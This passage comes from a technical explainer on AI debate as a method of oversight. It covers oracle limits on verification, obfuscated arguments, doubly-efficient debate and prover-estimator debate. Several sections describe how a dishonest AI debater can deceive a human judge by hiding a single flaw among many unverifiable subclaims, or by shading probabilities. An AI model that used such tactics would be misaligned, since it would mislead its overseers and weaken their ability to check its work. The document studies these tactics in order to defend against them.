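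The savings in reading carry over less well. Without an oracle, a judge who reads O(log n) bits can decide any PSPACE problem. With a random oracle, Russell and Sundaram prove that a judge who reads at most about n^k bits of the debate, for some fixed k, cannot decide even all of NP. Suppose the question is whether the oracle approves at least one string of 10,000 bits. A judge who reads 100 bits of debate can receive only 2^100 different messages, so the debate can direct the judge to only a tiny fraction of the 2^10,000 strings. The circuit debate avoided this problem because each gate has only two inputs, whereas a human judgment about a page of text has the whole page as its input.

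The same requirement changes which provers are needed for larger classes:

| Problems to decide | If the computation is fully known | With any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who cannot communicate | Two competing provers with cross-examination |
| All computable problems | Two provers who share entangled quantum bits | Two competing provers with pointers to texts of any length |

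Protocols for a fully known computation allow for every prover being dishonest, and even for the provers colluding. Protocols that work with any oracle assume that the two sides compete and play optimally, which is a much stronger assumption about AI models, particularly if both are copies of one model.

### One false answer among many

PSPACE includes computations far too long for anyone to run. Overseers usually just want to check a feasible piece of work with fewer human judgments than redoing it would take. For computations without an oracle, cryptographers already have methods for checking work with less effort than redoing it. The prover sends a short argument, and the verifier's time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of steps (about 40 for a trillion steps). An "argument" in this technical sense need only be sound against cheaters with limited computing power.

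*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proved that no such method covers all computations that consult an oracle. In the random oracle model (ROM), the oracle answers each new question at random and repeats its answer if asked again. For every time limit t, there are computations of t steps that no verifier can check with o(t) queries, meaning a number that becomes a vanishing fraction of t as t grows. This holds even if the verifier may err a third of the time, question the prover over many rounds, and run in time polynomial in t.

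Suppose one of the contract's 2,000 clauses is bad, but the prover reports 2,000 approvals. A verifier that asks people about m randomly chosen clauses misses the bad one with probability 1 − m/2,000, so it needs 1,334 questions to reduce that probability to at most a third.

The same arithmetic applied to the verifier who sampled brackets of a long formula, but there the prover can do better than list the assignment. It can encode its evidence so that a single false bracket causes errors in a large part of the encoding, which a few random reads then reveal. Encoding doesn't help with the contract, because 1,999 true approvals and one false one can be encoded flawlessly. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) points out that one incorrect oracle answer can change the outcome while every ordinary step of the computation remains valid. Only asking the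 oracle about that clause reveals the false approval.

The proof by Barbara and colleagues describes the cheater explicitly. It considers a computation whose outcome depends on t oracle answers, where reversing one answer can turn a true claim into a false one. The cheater runs the honest prover's program and gives it the oracle's real answers, except for one, which it reverses. The program then produces exactly the messages it would have sent if the claim were true. The verifier can detect the cheating only by querying the reversed answer, which it probably won't do if it makes only o(t) queries.

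This cheater needs no more computing power than the honest prover. Cryptography cannot help here because it protects a verifier only against cheaters who would need too much computing power. A companion theorem gives a lower bound on the length of the argument. For some claims that rest on a hidden piece of evidence of up to t bits, such as a satisfying assignment, no argument of o(t) bits is enough, even if the verifier may make polynomially many queries.

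A truthful opponent removes the difficulty by pointing to the bad clause. Single-prover protocols can also avoid it if we assume that a few wrong answers would not change the outcome, or that whoever supplies the answers signs them.

Some problems remain even when the verifier does not need to save queries. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) let the verifier do as much work as the original computation, or more, but require that it learn nothing about confidential evidence. Suppose a company says it has a molecule that passes 50 tests, and a partner wants to confirm this without learning the molecule's structure. The partner would have to submit the structure to order a test. If it never does, a dishonest company can pick any molecule and invent the results. The paper proves that, with a random oracle, some computations cannot be verified confidentially,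 either with one prover or through debate.

### How black is the box?

A random oracle is a poor model of a person. Its answer to one question gives no information about any other, whereas a lawyer who accepts clause 17 will almost certainly accept clause 18 if the wording is nearly the same. This predictability saves work. If the verifier has a predictor that is certain to be right about 1,960 of the clauses but may be wrong about the other 40, it only has to ask people about those 40. If it asks about only ten of them, it still has a three in four chance of missing a single false answer.

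The saving depends on the predictor being right whenever it is sure. High average accuracy is not enough, because a dishonest prover has an incentive to look for cases where the predictor is sure but wrong. Correlation between judgments makes the typical case easier but does not guarantee soundness, which concerns the worst case.

A better reason to distrust the black-box model is that theorists have drawn a wrong conclusion from it before. Many once believed that one prover could not in general certify that a formula has no satisfying assignment, because the corresponding claim fails for a particular oracle. Lund and colleagues then proved that one prover can do it by using the structure of the formula. Chang and colleagues conclude that results about random oracles should not discourage attempts to prove the opposite in the real world. Likewise, the theorem of Barbara and colleagues does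 not rule out a succinct protocol that uses some real regularity in human judgment.

In *Algebrization*, Aaronson and Wigderson identify a regularity that would be enough. A low-degree extension of an oracle is a polynomial that agrees with the oracle when all inputs are 0 or 1, is also defined at other points, and has bounded degree in each variable. A result that one class contains another "algebrizes" if, for every oracle and every low-degree extension of it, the result still holds when machines in the smaller class can query the oracle and those in the larger class can query the extension. Aaronson and Wigderson show that the theorems about one prover and PSPACE and about two separated provers and NEXP both algebrize. In the protocol for x ∨ y, the verifier needed the polynomial only for the last calculation, which it can also do for an oracle if it can query an extension.

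Such an extension exists mathematically for the lawyer's judgment. If the lawyer accepts any notice that is in writing or comes a month ahead, the value at x = 37 and y = 52 is 84, as before. But the lawyer cannot report that value, so someone else has to compute it from the lawyer's ordinary answers. With 20 yes-or-no features, the value at a typical point depends on all 1,048,576 answers.

An oracle that could answer such questions would also be far more powerful than a person. If the extension has degree 1 in each variable, setting every variable to 1/2 gives the average of all the oracle's answers. In the lawyer's example with two features, x + y − xy is then 3/4, and multiplying by 4, the number of cases, gives 3, the number of acceptable kinds of notice. With 20 features, one query would count the acceptable cases among more than a million. Aaronson and Wigderson credit this observation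 to Juma, Kabanets, Rackoff and Shpilka.

Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a protocol in which the verifier makes exactly one oracle query, however many the computation makes. The prover commits to two polynomials, G for the computation's queries and F for the answers, and gives a separate cryptographic argument that the computation accepts if those are the answers. The verifier then picks a random point u and checks that F(u) is what the oracle returns for G(u). If any answer is false, F and the oracle applied to G are different polynomials, so they agree at only a few points. For a computation with a million gates and an oracle of degree 100, they agree at no more than 10^8 points. In a number system of 2^128 elements, the false answer therefore escapes detection with probability at most about 3 in 10^31.

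This works for a database, because someone can read all the entries and compute the extension. Nobody has shown that human judgment is close to a low-degree polynomial, or how to query it at points that correspond to no real question. Chen and colleagues regard their protocol as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, an assumption that would be more plausible for people.

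If human judgment had a usable extension, overseers could check any PSPACE computation with one untrusted prover, and the theoretical case for a second, truthful one would largely disappear. Anyone who had the formula for human judgment could compute every judgment without human labour. Developers already train networks to predict human ratings, and such a network is a formula that anyone with the weights can write out. A classical protocol could prove that the network approves all 2,000 clauses of a contract, but overseers would still have to ask people to find out whether they approve the same clauses.

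## When the honest debater's computing power is limited

Debate works with any oracle, but the PSPACE theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real models have limited computing power, which can hurt the honest debater more than the dishonest one. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras imagine a debater who could reverse a "one-way" hash function. Such a function is easy to compute, but nobody can feasibly work back from an output to an input that produces it. Suppose Alice falsely claims that no 30-character password has a certain hash. With unlimited computing power, Bob could try every password and show the judge one that has this hash. With realistic limits, he can't do this, so he loses, although Alice needed only one sentence to make the false claim.

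Beth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's debate experiments with people, told Filan (2021) that debaters with unlimited computing power were "a totally unreasonable assumption". Barnes said a model may have tricks for some problems that look intractable to people, but not for all of them. Obfuscated arguments threaten even the more modest hope that honesty wins whenever both debaters know the right answer.

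### A flaw that neither side can find

An obfuscated argument is one that both sides know is flawed, although neither can feasibly locate the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example, which uses factoring. Suppose Alice claims that x is prime, when x is the product of two secret 300-digit primes.

Bob can show that she is wrong without knowing the factors. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, and this calculation doesn't use its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines the idea and is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of a number like x, and RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

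Alice defends her claim by dividing the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into q intervals and saying that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these q statements is false, and Bob has to choose one to challenge. If q is 10 and each interval seems equally likely to contain the factor, he has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing correctly. Alice then divides the interval he chose into ten, and so on. After three rounds, the chance that Bob's interval still contains the factor is 1 in 1,000, and it takes about 300 rounds to reach a single number. The judge divides x by that number, finds a remainder, and declares Alice the winner.

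Bob could instead present the primality test with a proof that it works. Alice can reply that the proof contains a mistake, though she can't say where. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, notes that the two sides now look similar to the judge. Any step of Bob's proof that the judge checks will be correct, and any step of Alice's argument will almost certainly be correct too. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, because the proof is short and Bob could probably convince the judge that a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor of x. They worry more about arguments where the judge can't see such a difference.

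Alice can produce an obfuscated argument without cryptography. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false, and she asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false: the first if A is false, the second if A is true. A slightly more elaborate version splits each assertion into two. After ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, exactly one of them false, and after twenty she has over a million. In ordinary language, she picks subclaims that an honest debater might plausibly make and that are about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong.

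### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano met this problem in the same physics debates that gave rise to cross-examination. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of the concepts. To find lay judges who were attentive but knew little physics, the team eventually required them to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They set the bar this high because they were looking for a clear, systematic advantage for honesty rather than a small statistical edge over a baseline.

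Whenever the dishonest side found a winning trick, the team changed the rules. One change was to add cross-examination. Another was to make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next point of dispute, which discouraged them from steering the discussion towards irrelevant points. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can recover those points by reaching it, but a dishonest one has no flaw to reach and keeps losing points.

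That rule doesn't help if the honest debater doesn't know where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano were able to construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They published three of these arguments, about a melting iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, as trees of claims and subclaims. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in any of the three except by looking at every claim.

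The honest arguments were also long. One had around 30 claims with less than half of it worked out, and the debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was whether it was certain or 96% likely. That small difference matters in a long argument, because if 30 independent claims must all be true and each is 96% likely, the chance that they all are is only 29%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim about unfamiliar physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

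If the rules treat an unresolved dispute as a draw, the dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument to force one, as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* notes. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about draws as much as about dishonest wins, because a method whose debates always end in draws is useless.

Barnes and Christiano had no fix, and concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could verify with that same power. If the debaters run in polynomial time, they are limited to problems in the class MA, which is like NP except that the algorithm checking the proof may toss coins and make occasional errors. Most complexity theorists believe that MA is far smaller than PSPACE. Longer arguments would be trustworthy only if they were robust, meaning that it would take many flaws to make the conclusion wrong.

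The experimental evidence for this is thin. Barnes said in the interview that the team had not robustly shown that the strategy works. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a practised debater could produce them reliably. Nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could spot the flaws. An expert in mechanics might well suspect an argument, for example because it avoided a simpler approach based on energy, but would still have to justify the suspicion to a layperson. The logical construction with A and F does not depend on the experiments, however. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still listed obfuscated arguments as an unsolved problem for debate.

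### Doubly-efficient debate

A reader of *Debate update* suggested having both debaters write out their whole argument at the start, in language the judge can understand, and letting each quote the other's text. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate uses the same idea and gives exact bounds for it.

"Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only modest computation and the judge far less. The dishonest debater may still have unlimited power. Let T be the number of steps needed to solve the problem, where predicting one human judgment counts as a step. If each question to a person always gets the same answer, the protocol works like the debate about the circuit, with human judgments among the steps:

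1. Alice writes out every step of the computation, including a prediction of each human judgment it uses.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries that it depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks that step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is correct.

If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob carries out the computation himself and compares the results line by line. The first line where they differ must be Alice's first mistake, because all the lines before it agree. Finding the flaw therefore takes Bob about as much work as solving the problem.

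Alice can no longer use her factoring trick, because the judge can't check "There is no factor in this interval" in a single step. She would have to write out a division for every candidate. For 91, she would need eight divisions, by the numbers from 2 to 9, and Bob would point to the division by 7. For x, she would need about 10^300 divisions, whereas Bob's primality test is short enough to write out in full.

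Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the following bounds, up to constant factors. S is the memory the computation uses, l is the length of a question to a person, and K measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's answers.

| Human answers and protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, halving debate | T log T | S log T | Constant |
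| Fixed, written transcript | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Random, written transcript | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The factor of log T comes from the log T bits needed to specify a position among T steps. For a computation of a million steps, log T is about 20, so the honest debater does roughly 20 times the work of solving the problem. The number of human judgments is the same as for a computation of a thousand steps. The first row is the halving debate. Earlier, it required Alice to know the result of 2^99 steps, but here T is small enough for her to run the whole computation.

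The same protocols work if Alice has to find a solution herself. She states it first, and the debate is then about the computation that checks it. The time bounds do not include the work of finding the solution. With human judgment as the oracle, the protocols cover NP and, if the oracle's answers are random, MA. Debaters with limited computing power can therefore reach the class that Barnes and Christiano had named as the limit, while people make very few of the judgments. Chen and colleagues look for similar efficiency with a single prover.

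### When people disagree

If people disagree about a question, the oracle's answer is random, as if it came from a randomly chosen person. Bob then can't just point to a wrong answer, because either answer may be possible. If Alice could choose among possible answers, she could choose the result, just as she could claim that 100 coin tosses all came up heads.

In the version for random answers, Alice states a probability for each step, and the debaters toss a coin together. Each picks a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's choice. They add the numbers and drop the whole part. If Alice picks 0.83 and Bob picks 0.46, the sum is 1.29 and the result is 0.29. The answer is "yes" if the result is no greater than Alice's probability. The coin is fair as long as one participant is honest. To keep the choices independent, each debater gets the other's number from a separate copy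 that can't see what is at stake.

Bob may stop the debate at any step and challenge Alice's probability, and the judge then asks many people that one question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters about that study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. Otherwise, Bob wins. If he never objects, the last line of the transcript decides the debate.

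The judge can't measure a probability exactly, so Alice could shift every one of them slightly in her favour, and over thousands of steps these shifts could change the result. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the computation is K-Lipschitz, which means that if no answer's probability changes by more than ε, the probability of the final result changes by less than K times ε.

For example, suppose the instructions are to ask 1,000 people a question to which everyone would answer no, and Alice raises each person's probability of a yes from 0 to 0.1%. If the result is the answer of one person picked at random, the chance of a yes also rises to 0.1%, so K is about 1. But if the result is whether an odd number of people said yes, the chance of "odd" rises from 0 to 43%, so K is at least 432. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to compute something so sensitive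 to small changes from human opinions. A majority vote with a clear margin is much less sensitive. If each of the 1,000 people says yes with probability 75%, K is below 4.

The number of human judgments grows with K² but not with T, so the protocol saves labour only if K is well below the square root of T. The table also leaves out a very large constant. The published protocol has the judge ask 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 people about the disputed step, which is about 20 million people when K is 1. Measuring a percentage to within five points takes only about 400 people, but the judge needs far more precision to keep Alice's shading harmless. The honest side is only guaranteed to win with probability 3/5, so cutting the error to 1% takes a majority verdict over about 130 debates. The proof wasn't meant to give small constants, and the paper's Lean version uses different ones.

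The debaters need even more precision. When K is 1, the proof has honest Alice predict, to within about a twelfth of a percentage point, the share of people who would say yes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that AI models may not be able to predict human judgments this accurately, and they leave open whether an approximate version would be enough.

### Everything has to be written down

The transcript takes the most work in doubly-efficient debate. Alice has to write all of it and Bob has to check it, though the judge reads almost none of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a large pull request, a set of proposed changes to a program. In an ordinary recursive debate, the reviewing model might say that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding model traces the function line by line, and the reviewer picks a line that calls an outside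 library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge looks up the version number and decides the debate, without anyone having had to explain the rest of the code.

In doubly-efficient debate, the coder must explain in advance how and why every piece of the code works, answering every plausible objection. If a code change has 20,000 lines and each line takes 50 simple statements to justify, the explanation runs to a million statements, or about 20 million words at 20 words per statement. The judge may read only one of those statements. A company might pay for such an explanation once, for a change to a critical system, but training requires a great many of them.

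Some arguments are too long to write even once. A model may flag a likely bug because it saw similar code thousands of times in training, much as an experienced physicist senses which approach will work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a human-checkable version of such a judgment could be about as long as the training data. In theory, a computation that people can follow need only be polynomially longer than the model's own, but when the model's computation is large, even a quadratic increase makes it far too long in practice.

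Recursion would solve this if it were safe. Suppose the model's reasoning consists of 1,000 such judgments, and each can be unpacked into 1,000 steps that a person could check, so the full transcript has a million steps. If Alice writes only her 1,000 judgments and then unpacks the one that Bob challenges, she writes 2,000 steps in total. But she could include judgments that neither side can verify directly and make exactly one of them false. Bob would then have to unpack all 1,000 to find it, which again takes a million steps.

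One attempt to rescue recursion was to let Bob test whether Alice could really know what she claims. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. He knows the answer and she can't work it out, so her failure suggests that she was bluffing about x too. The test requires Bob to make up problems with known answers that Alice can't tell apart from the real ones, and for some problems he can't. If the task is to find an input with a given hash, making up a solved example may be as hard as solving the original. Alice could also say "I don't know" to every test question, and then Bob would have to show that the tests were no harder than the questions she claimed to have answered. The researchers could not make this protocol work and moved on to prover-estimator debate, in which Bob gives probabilities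 and no longer has to find the flaw.

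## Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. To earn a reward, Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but neither the programmer nor the reviewer can say where. Under the new rules, the reviewer can give low probabilities to the claims that its parts work, and the programmer can't show that these are unreasonable. To do better, the programmer has to supply enough tests to show that the code is probably right, even if any one test proves little.

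### The rules

The debate has d rounds, and the stakes grow by a factor ρ from each round to the next.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no. If it matches Alice's answer, she earns 1/ρ^(d+1).
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into q subclaims, with an agreed rule for combining their answers, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true".
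3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Each may depend on the answers to earlier subclaims, so in effect he gives a probability for every one of the 2^q combinations of answers.
4. A random draw picks one combination, and the rule turns it into 1 (true) or 0 (false) for the current claim. If Alice said "too low", she earns this number minus Bob's earlier probability, times the stake. If she said "too high", she earns the opposite. If she said "about right", she earns nothing.
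5. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, Bob's probability for it stands, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After d rounds, the judge decides the last claim directly. Alice's reward follows the same formula, with the judge's verdict in place of the draw and a stake of 1.

The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. With two rounds and ρ = 4, the stakes are 1/64 for the opening answer, 1/16 for the first round, 1/4 for the second, and 1 for the judge's verdict.

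Step 4 is a consistency check. Suppose Bob gives some code a 10% chance of being correct, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 80%. If Alice said "too low", she earns 0.7 times the stake on average. She earns nothing for showing that Bob is inconsistent unless she also says whether his estimate is too low or too high.

### Stability

Bob could try to cheat an honest Alice by spreading a large error over many subclaims. Suppose Alice makes a true claim that holds only if all 99 of its subclaims are true. Bob says the claim is certainly false because exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each subclaim a 98/99 probability of being true, which is almost right, even though his answer to the main question is completely wrong.

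A condition called ρ-stability limits this trick. A combining rule is ρ-stable for a given set of true answers if the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated. The rule "all must be true" has ρ = 99 for 99 true subclaims, because Bob's error probabilities of 1/99 add up to 1.

A majority vote is much more stable. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 papers must change sides to flip the majority. If each is wrong with probability at most 1%, the expected number of wrong papers is at most 0.66, so the probability that 17 or more are wrong is at most 0.66/17, or 3.9%. In larger votes with two-thirds support, a sixth of all the papers must flip, which is a quarter of those in favour, so ρ is 4 however many papers there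 are. If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one error among them overturns it and ρ is 50.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) equates the smallest possible ρ with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory. Scientists use a similar idea informally in meta-analyses, where they often drop one study at a time to see whether the overall conclusion still holds.

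Stability guarantees the honest prover a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Take two rounds with ρ = 4, and suppose Alice's answer is right but Bob gives it probability 0. There are three points at which he can return to the truth:

- If his probabilities for the first subclaims are all correct, the combined answer contradicts his opening estimate. Alice earns the full stake of 1/16.
- If he keeps the first round consistent with his lie, stability forces him to be wrong by at least 1/4 on some subclaim. Alice picks it, and if he is truthful from then on, she earns at least 1/4 of a stake of 1/4, which is again 1/16.
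- If he keeps lying to the end, he must be wrong by at least 1/16 on the claim that reaches the judge, where the stake is 1.

Each round can shrink Bob's error by at most a factor of 4, and the stake grows by the same factor, so delay doesn't help him. He loses the least, 1/64, by agreeing with Alice at the start.

An unstable argument gives Alice no such protection. If both rounds need all of 99 subclaims to be true and the stakes are still set for ρ = 4, her reward is only Bob's error on the last claim, which can be as small as 1/9,801. The protocol then can't distinguish her from a dishonest prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, because an honest prover may lose with an unstable argument but a dishonest one doesn't gain from it. An honest prover needs only one stable argument for the answer, and training should lead it to choose that one.

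### The error in the first version

The 2025 version defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who found and fixed the error, are co-authors of the corrected version of July 2026. The old definition limited changes in each subclaim's conditional probability, given the answers to earlier subclaims, while the new one limits changes in its marginal, or overall, probability.

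The difference matters when errors are correlated. For example, if Bob gives each of nine true subclaims a 10% chance of being false, regardless of the earlier answers, a majority vote on them comes out false in only 0.09% of draws. If he instead gives a 10% chance that all nine are false together, each subclaim still has a marginal probability of 90%, but the majority is false in 10% of draws.

The old definition covered only estimates whose conditional probabilities were close to the truth after every possible sequence of earlier answers. Bob's second estimate is far from the truth when the first subclaim comes out false. But Alice sees only the sequence that was drawn. In nine draws out of ten, the first subclaim comes out true, Bob's remaining conditional probabilities are exactly right, and she finds no error larger than 10%. The old proof treated this as enough for stability to apply.

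Under the corrected definition, the vote has ρ = 9/5, because five of nine answers must flip. No rule that depends on its subclaims can have ρ below 1, since Bob can always claim that the errors occur together. The 2025 proof used values below 1, so errors shrank as they moved up the argument. In the corrected theorem errors can grow, and the rising stakes compensate for this. The corrected rule for a two-thirds majority needs the stakes to grow by a factor of only 4 per round, whereas Brown-Cohen and Irving needed a factor of at least 1/ε, or 100 for ε = 1%.

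### Estimates that Alice can't fault

The other half of the theorem concerns a dishonest Alice. For every strategy she might use, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is as small as we like, at a price. Bob's circuit has size of order q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η², where n is the length of the question, and each of its gates may call on Alice's own strategy. This half needs no stability, and Alice's subclaims can be as hard as she likes.

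Bob can't be expected to know the truth about such subclaims, so the proof only requires that Alice can't tell his estimates from the truth. The idea comes from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which examines what it means to give a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years when each patient either survives or doesn't. In its hypothetical example, a medical board receives patients' files with outcomes that are either real or simulated from the predictions. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test in a given family, the probability that the test outputs 1 differs by at most ε between the real and simulated files.

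Such a predictor can be wrong about every patient. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient test can tell which are which. Then predicting 1/2 for each patient passes every efficient test. Dwork and colleagues also prove that a good predictor need not be complicated, even if nature is. If the tests are circuits of size s that are given at most the prediction for the patient being tested, a predictor with size on the order of s/ε² suffices. If the board may also query the predictor about other patients, the known constructions are far larger, and under plausible assumptions their size cannot be polynomial in both s and 1/ε.

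In debate, the subclaims take the place of the patients, and the tests are whatever Alice can compute. She sees Bob's probabilities only for the debate she is in, which is the easier case. The proof builds Bob's estimates by online gradient descent, a method that corrects a guess step by step in response to the errors it meets:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all 2^q combinations of answers.
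2. Look for a test, built from Alice's strategy, that tells Bob's estimates from the truth by a margin of at least δ.
3. If there is one, shift the estimates in the direction that reduces the margin, and adjust them so that they are still probabilities. Then look for another test.
4. If there is none, stop.

Suppose Bob starts by giving every subclaim a 50% chance of being true, but half of the subclaims are about long intervals, and 60% of those are false. The test "long interval, and false" is positive for 30% of the true answers but only 25% of the answers drawn from Bob's estimates. The next correction therefore lowers his probabilities for long intervals. Each correction brings the estimates closer to the truth by some minimum amount, so the process ends after at most about 2^q/δ² steps. Bob's circuit only has to repeat those corrections.

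Alice's reward in each round is one of the tests. If Bob's estimates were the truth, the consistency check would give her nothing on average, so when she can't tell his estimates from the truth, she earns at most 2δ per round. Her only other reward is for the opening answer, and an answer drawn from Bob's estimate agrees with hers about as often as the true answer does.

Together, the two halves give an equilibrium result. Alice is the leader and Bob the follower in a Stackelberg game, because the proof can construct Bob only once Alice's strategy is fixed. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, which is more than 95% when ε = 1%. The small number ε sets how close the players must be to equilibrium, how rarely the assumptions may fail and how exact Bob must be.

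Developers can also use Alice's average payoff to detect failed training, because it falls below the known honest level if the AI models can't produce stable arguments that they understand.

### An obfuscated argument in two rounds

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into four subclaims, all of which must be true, and later splits one of those into four again. Exactly one of the 16 final steps is false, and neither side has any idea which. (A real case would have far too many steps to check.) This rule has ρ = 4 for four true subclaims, so the stakes are again 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

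In ordinary recursive debate, Bob would reach the false step with probability 1/16, so Alice would win 15 times out of 16.

In prover-estimator debate, both players know that the claim is false, so Bob gives it probability 0 and Alice gets nothing for her opening answer. In the first round, he says that exactly one of the four subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Every draw then contains one false subclaim, so the combined answer is always false. This matches his opening estimate, so Alice earns nothing whichever direction she named.

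Alice picks a subclaim to which Bob gave probability 3/4 and splits it into four parts. Bob now assigns probability 3/4 to all four parts being true, and 1/16 to each of the four cases in which exactly one part is false. The combined answer is true in 3/4 of draws, which matches his earlier estimate, so Alice's average reward is again 0.

The part that the prover picks for the judge has probability 15/16. If she says this is too low, she gains 1/16 with probability 15/16 and loses 15/16 with probability 1/16, so her expected gain is 0. It is also 0 if she says "too high". She therefore averages 0 over the whole debate, while an honest prover with a stable argument is guaranteed at least 1/64.

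If the claim were true, Bob could give the same estimates, but he would lose 1/16 when the judge found the last step correct. In this example, the protocol distinguishes the honest argument from the obfuscated one without anyone finding the flaw.

Bob has to give a probability for every combination of answers, to show how the subclaims depend on each other. If he instead gave each of the first four an independent 3/4 chance, a draw would make all four true 32% of the time, though his opening estimate was 0. Alice could then say "too low" and earn about 0.020 on average, more than the 1/64 she is guaranteed by being honest.

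### The price of 2^q combinations

Listing those combinations makes Bob's circuit exponentially large in q. The list has 2^q entries, the construction may need a number of corrections proportional to 2^q, and a test that reads the whole list can add another factor of 2^q.

| Subclaims per round (q) | Combinations of answers | Factor 2^(3q) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 billion |
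| 99 | 6 × 10^29 | 2.5 × 10^89 |

At q = 2, as in the halving debate, the factor is harmless. But if both halves must be correct, ρ is also 2, and the protocol saves nothing over searching every branch. It saves work only when ρ is well below q. The natural way to achieve this is to rest each claim on many pieces of evidence, so that the claim still holds if any few of them fail. The vote on 99 papers does this with ρ = 4, but the size of Bob's circuit exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

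Nesting small votes helps only in part. Suppose 81 papers all support a claim. In a single vote, 41 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the result, so ρ is about 2. Four levels of three-input votes reduce the factor 2^(3q) to 512, but 16 well-placed errors can overturn the result, so ρ for the whole vote rises to about 5.

The accuracy Bob needs also increases the size of his circuit. A dishonest Alice may receive up to η, so η must be smaller than the honest payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1). The circuit size contains 1/η², so it grows at least as fast as ρ^(2d), whereas expanding the whole argument takes q^d steps. Bob can therefore need less computation than full expansion only if q is greater than ρ². For ρ = 4, that means at least 17 subclaims per round, where 2^(3q) is already about 2 × 10^15. Ignoring constant factors, Bob needs less computation at ρ = 4 only for arguments with more than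 about 10^140 final steps. For ρ = 2, the threshold is about 5 × 10^21.

These figures come from an upper bound, and a more efficient Bob may well exist. The theorem applies as questions grow longer while q stays fixed, so it does not guarantee efficiency gains at realistic sizes. UK AISI lists removing any of the factors, or showing that they are necessary, as an open problem. It traces the exponential factor to the way the proof sets up Bob's probabilities, one subclaim at a time, and asks whether another notion of stability would avoid it.

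### Testing the assumptions

The honest prover must know the answer to every subclaim it might put forward, not just to the original question. Irving explained why the theorem needs this requirement in the discussion below the 2025 summary. Any problem can be rewritten in terms of a polynomial whose values at many points all carry information about the answer, like the low-degree extensions that single-prover protocols use. This would provide as much redundant evidence as needed, and hence stability. But the prover would usually be unable to compute the values, so it would not know whether its own subclaims were true.

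Alice also has to judge Bob's errors accurately, because she must take the debate to the subclaim where he is most wrong. UK AISI would like a proof that requires less accuracy from her.

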